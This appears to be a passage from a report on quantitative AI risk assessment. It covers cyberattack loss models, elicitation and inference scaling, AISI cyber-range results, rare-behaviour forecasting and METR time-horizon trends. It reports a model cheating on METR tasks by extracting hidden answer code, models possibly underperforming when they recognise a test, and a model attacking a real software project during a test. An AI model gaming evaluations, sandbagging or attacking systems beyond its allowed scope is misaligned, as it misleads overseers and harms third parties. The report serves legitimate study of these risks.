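No factor more than doubles, but the yearly loss rises more than fivefold. To succeed, an invoice has to reach someone who can pay it (50 percent), convince that person (10 percent without AI, 15 percent with it) and get past the bank's checks (20 percent). AI helps only with the second step, but a defender can work on any of the three. If the banks let through 10 percent of false invoices instead of 20, the loss with AI would halve.

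Experts rarely know such figures exactly, so Murray and colleagues ask for a lowest plausible value, a highest and a best guess. Suppose the best guess for attempts with AI is 100 per gang, but anything from 60 to 400 is plausible. The yearly loss could then be anywhere from $6.75 million to $45 million. The average changes too. For quantities like this one, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with the mean

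*μ* = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the best guess and *b* the highest. The mean here is about 143 attempts, because the range extends much further above the best guess than below it, and the expected loss rises from $11.25 million to $16.1 million.

If the chance of convincing the victim is also uncertain, between 10 and 30 percent, the possible loss ranges from $4.5 million to $90 million. Two extreme values seldom occur together, so Murray and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every factor, calculates the loss and repeats this many times to show how often each loss occurs.

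To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues choose a benchmark and ask experts what value a factor would take if a particular task were the hardest that an AI could reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and fill in the values between them. An assessor can then look up the value for any benchmark score, including one expected of a future system. Suppose the experts put the chance of convincing a victim at 15 percent for the hardest task that current AI can solve and at 25 percent for a much harder one. If forecasters expect AI to solve the harder task in two years, the assessor enters 25 percent and gets a yearly loss of $18.75 million.

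This forecast assumes that the banks, the victims and the number of gangs don't change, which becomes less realistic with every year. Murray and colleagues were considering the next 12 months. Jackson and colleagues doubt that a single typical attack can represent even one year of risk, because attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They rated attackers from OC1, for hobbyists, to OC5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

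| Attacker level | Attacks modelled | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing that leads to payment fraud | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion; break-ins through phishing and password-stealing software | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large one | Organisations with money or valuable data |
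| OC4 | Sabotage of a small facility; sabotage of a large one | Critical infrastructure |
| OC5 | Espionage | Targets of interest to states |

The figures for attacks without AI came from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and case studies, and mostly dated from before attackers widely used AI. The models' steps came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. The researchers generally left out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. A specialist reviewed each model.

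The researchers measured AI's hacking ability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. In late 2025, a leading model solved about 60 percent of Cybench, but frontier models solved no more than 12.5 percent of BountyBench.

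Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect in one of the nine risk models through a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts discuss or see the group's answers and may revise their own. A single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so to cover all nine risk models, the researchers had language models play experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked for implausible answers.

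The AI of 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models, and all four factors contributed to the increase. The loss rose considerably further for an AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. AI did not consistently favour amateurs or states. The tactics that gained most were getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds because Murray and colleagues selected only attacks that they expected AI to affect. They also assumed that attackers could use all of an AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a freely available model. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on. However, the simulated experts predicted a lower total risk than the human experts did, especially for the most capable AI, so the totals may be too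 low if the human experts were right. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

The method also does little to find unlisted risks. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks with a historical record, and they acknowledge that this could exclude new combinations, such as an AI agent that uses a self-spreading program to attack driverless cars.

### Bayesian networks and thresholds

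Regulators often want to know whether a system exceeds a risk threshold. The American aviation authority, for example, requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 aircraft-years. A 2026 proposal, which shares several authors with the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, would use Bayesian networks to set comparable thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

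A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each circle stands for something uncertain and each arrow for an influence. Each circle has a table of probabilities that depend on the circles pointing to it. In the invoice example, the outcome might be a yearly loss above $10 million, with arrows from the AI's skill at fraud and the strength of the banks' checks.

| Chance of a loss above $10 million | Weak checks | Strong checks |
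|---|---|---|
| AI is skilled at fraud | 60% | 10% |
| AI is not skilled at fraud | 5% | 1% |

Suppose the regulator will order an audit if the chance of such a loss exceeds 20 percent. It first estimates a 30 percent chance that the AI is skilled and a 50 percent chance that the checks are weak, which makes the chance of the loss about 13 percent. The AI then passes a test that 90 percent of skilled systems pass but only 20 percent of unskilled ones do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI is skilled rises to 66 percent and the chance of the loss to 24 percent, so the regulator orders the audit. If all the banks then adopt strong checks, the chance of the loss falls to 7 percent, although the AI is as capable as before.

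SaferAI's simulations also use a simplified Bayesian network that leaves out many of the links between factors. A fuller network can represent those links but requires many more estimates. For example, a yes-or-no outcome with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, and there is little data to estimate them from. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers responding to defences that were a response to earlier attacks.

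### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

The paper by Jackson and colleagues is based on a workshop where 22 experts discussed both proposals. None of them had a criterion for deciding when a set of scenarios covers enough of the danger, even in cybersecurity, which has good catalogues of attacks. The paper therefore suggests treating many current estimates as lower bounds, which can show that a pathway deserves attention but not that a system is safe.

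Adding factors to a risk model does not necessarily improve it, because the number of pairs that might be linked rises from ten with five factors to 45 with ten. Most models treat factors as independent, even though an AI that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at avoiding detection. Participants doubted that the available data could support more complicated models.

Expert input was also a bottleneck, because few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. The workshop considered using professional forecasters or simulated experts instead. Forecasters may not be able to judge highly technical steps, and simulated experts raise a circularity problem, because the AI systems producing the estimates resemble the ones being assessed.

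Validating the models was the hardest problem, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. In an uplift study, for instance, novices attempt a task with and without AI, and researchers can compare the difference in their results with the model's estimate for that step. Researchers can also vary the inputs and see whether the same factors stay the most important. This can expose a fragile model, although a model that passes may still be wrong.

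An error in the capability tests would affect every risk model that relies on them, and better calculations can't correct for an ability that the tests missed. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included the chance that testers had failed to bring out an AI's full ability, it would outweigh every other uncertainty.

### What companies have promised to look for

AI companies have made few written commitments to search for unlisted risks. Most of the twelve companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another SaferAI study, scored near zero on this. Most policies name risk categories in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and include no process for detecting other risks.

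SaferAI scored the companies on 65 criteria from its own framework. Totals ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Low scores are not surprising, because the framework borrows from industries with decades more practice. But a company that matched the highest score among its peers on every criterion would reach 54 percent, which suggests that much of the shortfall is avoidable. On identifying risks, both known and unknown, that company would score 47 percent, against a median of 16 percent.

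The law may also discourage ambitious promises. In California, a large developer that violates its own published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that commits to an open-ended search takes on a duty that a competitor promising less does not have.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without tying them to a measurable condition. Without a stated limit, no one can tell from an estimated 24 percent chance of a large loss whether to act.

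### False precision

Critics can fairly say that these methods turn guesses into official-looking numbers, and using wide likelihood bands only partly addresses this problem. Suppose a pathway has five steps, and the estimate for each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, the combined estimate will typically be wrong by a factor of up to about 12. If the errors all lean the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of up to 243. A likelihood band that spans a factor of ten is too narrow in both cases.

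Wisakanto and colleagues concede that different assessors may not reproduce the same risk levels, but argue that written steps and assumptions are easier to criticise than an unexplained opinion that a danger is "plausible". SaferAI found some evidence for this when it asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which it had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, and could not have caught the errors from a conclusion alone. The test involved only one reviewer in one field, and it does not show that the other nine figures were right.

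Readers can also check the severity scale of Wisakanto and colleagues for discrepancies, because the table is public. Four of its six bands equate each death with $10 million of damage, but the fourth band pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million per death. If $400 billion was intended, a disaster costing $100 billion belongs one band lower.

Checking a risk model's total is much harder than checking its steps. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cybercrime and the yearly figures barely move, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model. But AI and attackers' habits change at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused a rise or fall in damage. There are also no yearly figures for attacks that have never happened.

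Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the possible defences in the same order. That ranking is enough for a bank choosing between stricter invoice checks and staff training, but a regulator who must certify that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in a million needs an estimate of that probability.

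## Experiments that test for abilities a system has not yet shown

Test scores are only a lower bound on what an AI can do, so assessors use elicitation to look for abilities that ordinary tests miss.

Suppose a tester asks a language model to find an error in a company's accounts, and it fails. The tester could tell it to work step by step, give it a spreadsheet program, train it further on a few hundred solved examples, or let it work for an hour instead of a minute. If it then finds the error, other people with the same tools and budget could probably get the same result. An assessor who tried none of these methods would have recorded that the model couldn't find the error.

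### What elicitation is worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much five kinds of additions had improved AI systems: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and act over many steps), picking the best of several answers, and generating extra training data. They measured each improvement by how much more computing power a developer would need for training to achieve the same gain. For example, if a web browser raises a model's score from 40 to 55 percent, and a model without one would need five times the training compute to score 55 percent, the browser's benefit equals that of a fivefold increase in training compute.

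Most of the additions improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some matched an increase of more than 20-fold. They were also cheap. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from published results on the models of the time and ran no experiments of their own.

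*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a rough estimate that a model trained with a tenth of the compute of a larger one needs about 25 times as much computing per task to match its results. Extra computing per task makes up the difference only up to a point, because scores eventually level off and the larger model stays ahead when both use the same amount.

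### How scores rise with the computing budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and each one takes computing time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined what testers miss because of these limits. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. They gave six leading models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks, summarised the models' earlier work so that they didn't run out of memory, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

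| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the experiment | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
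| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already used generous limits. HealthBench is different, since even 600 times the usual budget had almost no effect. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see if it crashes. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

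Some of these gains may overstate what a model could do for an ordinary user. In half of the runs, the testers told the model whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, repeated attempts added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9 without it. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was right, but a user without the answers might not know which one to pick. This is less of a problem for hackers, because they can usually see whether they have got in.

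Larger token budgets greatly improve models' performance on hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reported that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved at a limit of 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but testing is expensive because many tasks must each be repeated enough times to get a reliable success rate.

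Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an AI uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long job, and billions on a week-long job. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours to 14.

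### Britain's simulated networks

AISI also builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs AI models to break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
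| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
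| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish any of the ranges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the next best model completed 16. It was still making progress when attempts reached the 100-million-token limit. No model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the network was safe from all of them.

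The model's failure on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, was also hard to interpret. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished both ranges.

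Those networks had weaknesses AISI had planted for the models to find. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

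The test conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so members of the public using them would not get the same results. Switching them off makes sense in a test of ability, because attackers may find a way around them. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. Because of the missing defenders and the extra access, attacks on a well-guarded company could succeed less often than those in the test.

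Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI used different targets, so both results can be right. "Hardened" has no standard meaning, so comparing the two results requires knowing which defences each tester had installed.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in a test

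A test of a thousand questions will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million queries, even though such a failure matters for a model that gets billions of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such failures from tests in which none occurred.

A model's answers are partly random, so two questions may both get a refusal even though one has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Testers can get the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's own calculations, without waiting for the answer to appear. They then look at how quickly the highest probability rises as they test more questions.

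Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only the riskiest one in *n* questions reaches. For large *n*, Jones and colleagues assume that

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* / *n*ᵏ

where *c* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest questions in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century.

In an invented example with two points instead of ten, the one-in-100 question has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the one-in-1,000 question a one-in-100,000 chance. The values of −ln *Q* are 13.8 and 11.5, so asking ten times as many questions multiplies −ln *Q* by five-sixths. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 8.0. The riskiest of 100,000 questions should therefore have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time someone asks it.

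The risk across all users can be high even if no single question is very risky. If each of 100,000 questions had a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer would be about 10 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they predicted how risky the riskiest question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. An estimate that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

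The method assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Attackers change their questions when the old ones fail, so the risk they pose could be higher than the method's estimate. Jones and colleagues never tested the method against billions of queries, because checking an estimate at that scale would have cost too much.

Later researchers have found other ways to measure rare behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered version and corrects for the difference. The method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 samples to produce one harmful answer on average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) splits a rare event into less rare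 stages. For example, if one answer in ten is bad, and one in ten of those is much worse, then one in 100 is much worse. Across 12 models, the estimates varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts, so a developer can't safely reuse a figure from one product for another.

### Predicting abilities by fine-tuning weaker models

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as developers train larger models. Every model below a certain size does no better than chance on a task, and then a larger one succeeds. Testing the small models in the usual way gives no warning, because they all score about the same.

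Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more training examples bring it forward further. They measured a model's general strength by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers spend more compute on training. They then described the loss at which an ability appears as

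*E*(*D*) = *b* × (log *D*)ᵃ + *h*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *a*, *b* and *h* are constants fitted to the results.

Suppose a developer's best model has a loss of 1.95 and can't do a task when simply asked. With 10,000 fine-tuning examples, the ability appears in weaker versions of the model once their loss falls to 2.2. With 1,000 examples it appears at 2.1, and with 100 at 2.0. If the pattern continues, it will appear at 1.9 with only ten examples, few enough to put in a prompt. The developer can then work out how much more training compute would bring the loss down to 1.9, and so roughly which future model will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

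Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks, using models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to predict results for models with 7 and 13 billion. The abilities appeared close to where they had predicted. On a general knowledge test, they could predict successfully from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. They also predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 series would start solving a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so they couldn't check.

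This method gives only a fourfold lead in compute, whereas OpenAI has predicted scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute on tasks where models had already begun to improve. This method also requires someone to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it. It may work less well for AI agents that have to combine many skills.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied how predictable these jumps are by comparing ten training runs of the same small model that differed only in their random starting values. An ability could appear at quite different points in different runs, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. A prediction based on one run could therefore be wrong for another, even with the same design and data.

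*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes 30 training runs of a small language model in which researchers watched for an internal component that one ability builds on. The order in which the runs formed the component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained the ability. The component typically formed when about 15 percent of the training needed to reach the ability remained. This method works only when researchers already know which component to look for, and nobody has a list of such components for the abilities that worry governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make sudden abilities easier to predict.

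### Safety margins

Developers don't retest a model every time someone finds a better way to use it, so a test result has to fall far enough below a danger threshold to allow for improvements before the next test. This gap is the safety margin.

Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release if it can complete 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. In an illustration from AISI, a model scores 5 percent with 2 million tokens per task but might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

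The developer also expects users to build better tools before the next test. It assumes these tools will improve performance as much as five times the training compute would, as most of the additions in Davidson and colleagues' review did. At MIRI's conversion rate, this equals about 9.5 times the tokens, or 3.25 more doublings, which adds 17.5 points.

| Token limit in the test | Score | Margin for larger budgets | Margin for better tools | Highest score that would pass |
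|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 25 points | 17.5 points | None |
| 50 million | 30% | 0 points | 17.5 points | 22.5% |

With the cheaper test, the margins add up to 42.5 points, which is more than the threshold, so even a score of zero would not show that the model was safe. The expensive test needs a smaller margin, so it could clear a weaker model, but this model fails because its score of 30 percent is above the 22.5 percent limit. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different tasks and years and assumes that scores keep rising in a straight line.

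How far a model scores below a threshold is less useful for predicting how the next model will perform. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every completed run. Counting partial progress can give more warning. On The Last Ones, earlier models were completing half of the steps before any model finished.

A developer can also take precautions whenever its tests fail to rule out a danger. OpenAI's highest cyber rating, "Critical", covers models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. When an Astra model did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out this level, the company announced steps in response without waiting for a definite result. This approach reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability, but it can delay a harmless model if the tests are too crude to rule out the danger.

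### Abilities that testers overlook

All these methods test only for abilities that someone has already thought of. Jones and colleagues need a way to recognise the harmful behaviour, and Snell and colleagues need examples of the task. Zero Energy was more open-ended, because the models had to find their own way in. They ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. But AISI had chosen the goal, and a test of breaking into networks would not reveal an unexpected ability to manipulate financial markets, for example.

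A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it refuses or does worse than it could, testers may mistake this for a lack of ability, and a larger token budget won't necessarily help. Making tests more realistic may reduce the problem but creates other dangers. In AISI's July 2026 incident, a model with internet access attacked a real software project during a test.

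Results also go out of date quickly. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between two versions with the same name. By May 2026, the best models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's main set of hacking problems, so those tasks could no longer measure improvement. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

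## Extending measured trends five years ahead

To forecast five years ahead, assessors usually take something they have measured for several years, work out how fast it has changed, and assume that rate will continue. They have to choose what to measure and which years to take the rate from, and the choice of years alone can change the forecast more than a thousandfold.

### Training compute and efficiency

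Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is fairly easy to project because companies plan their chip orders and data centres well in advance. But better methods also let developers get the same result from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching this year's best model would take a sixth as much compute next year.

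Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency. If a developer's training compute triples and its efficiency improves sixfold every year, its effective compute grows 18-fold a year, or about 1.9 million-fold in five years. A forecaster who counted only training compute would expect a 243-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for 62 percent of the growth in this example. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that efficiency accounts for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of real AI progress.

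Training compute alone has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Outsiders typically overestimated the compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out their ideas.

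Developers have also changed how they train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss can't measure any improvement from this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists four OpenAI models that show the effect. The last column is AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability.

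| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Developers can also shift the loss by changing the training recipe or the test format, and each company measures it with its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

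### Combining benchmarks into one index

Scores on a single benchmark make a poor trend line because they can't go above 100 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 on a benchmark for reproducing published research, and had saturated it fifteen months later.

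Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As of spring 2026 it combined 37, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The underlying method gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that the share of a benchmark a model solves is

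*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models scored on both an old test and a new one connect the two, so the index can keep rising after the old test is no longer useful.

With an illustrative slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty solves 88 percent of it, and a model 10 points below solves 12 percent. A model 25 points above solves 99.3 percent, and one 30 points above solves 99.8 percent. A few faulty questions would hide the difference between those last two models. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, and its newest scores depend on the few benchmarks that still separate the best models.

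Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A forecaster worried about AI-written malware would do better to extend a different trend line from one worried about AI-designed experiments.

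Epoch AI found that the top score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two. Growth sped up around April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning.

"Twice as fast" refers only to points on the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A rise from 20 to 21 degrees is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 30 to 31, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on a capability index is as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160. If Lewis is right, the shape of a curve can't settle whether AI progress is exponential.

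### How METR measures a task time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI ability by the task time horizon, which was introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI itself usually works several times faster.

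METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person 2 hours and another 8 counts as 4 hours long (√(2 × 8) = 4). METR estimates the length of tasks that have no reliable times. The AI attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

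METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is a task's length, the AI's chance of completing it is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ)

where *H* and *k* are the values that fit best. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half, so *H* is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which (*t*/*H*)ᵏ equals one quarter. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a 50 percent horizon of about 14 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour. Those two figures imply that *k* is about 0.53, which makes the curve very shallow. The model would complete about 69 percent of three-hour tasks and still manage 40 percent of thirty-hour ones.

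A model with a 50 percent chance of success on two-hour tasks may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses the model for one kind of work may therefore find it far more or less reliable than the average.

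The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR moved from its old set of 170 tasks to this one, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

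Cheating can also distort a model's measured horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated before its release, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in that set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

Still, the rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line up or down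 without changing its slope.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, and that difficulty rises steadily only outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Some of the fast growth in those years may have occurred because longer tasks in this range were barely harder, which would make those years a poor basis for predicting the next five.

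### The five-year calculation

By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements in November, using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

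If the horizon is *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2ⁿ, where *n* = *t*/*d*

The table starts from 40 hours in November 2026 and projects five years (1,826 days) ahead, using four doubling times that METR has published for different periods. It counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Growth in five years | Horizon in late 2031 | Time until the horizon is one working year |
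|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 640-fold | 13 working years | 3.0 years |
| 131 days | From 2023, measured in January 2026 | 15,700-fold | 310 working years | 2.0 years |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 104,000-fold | 2,100 working years | 1.7 years |
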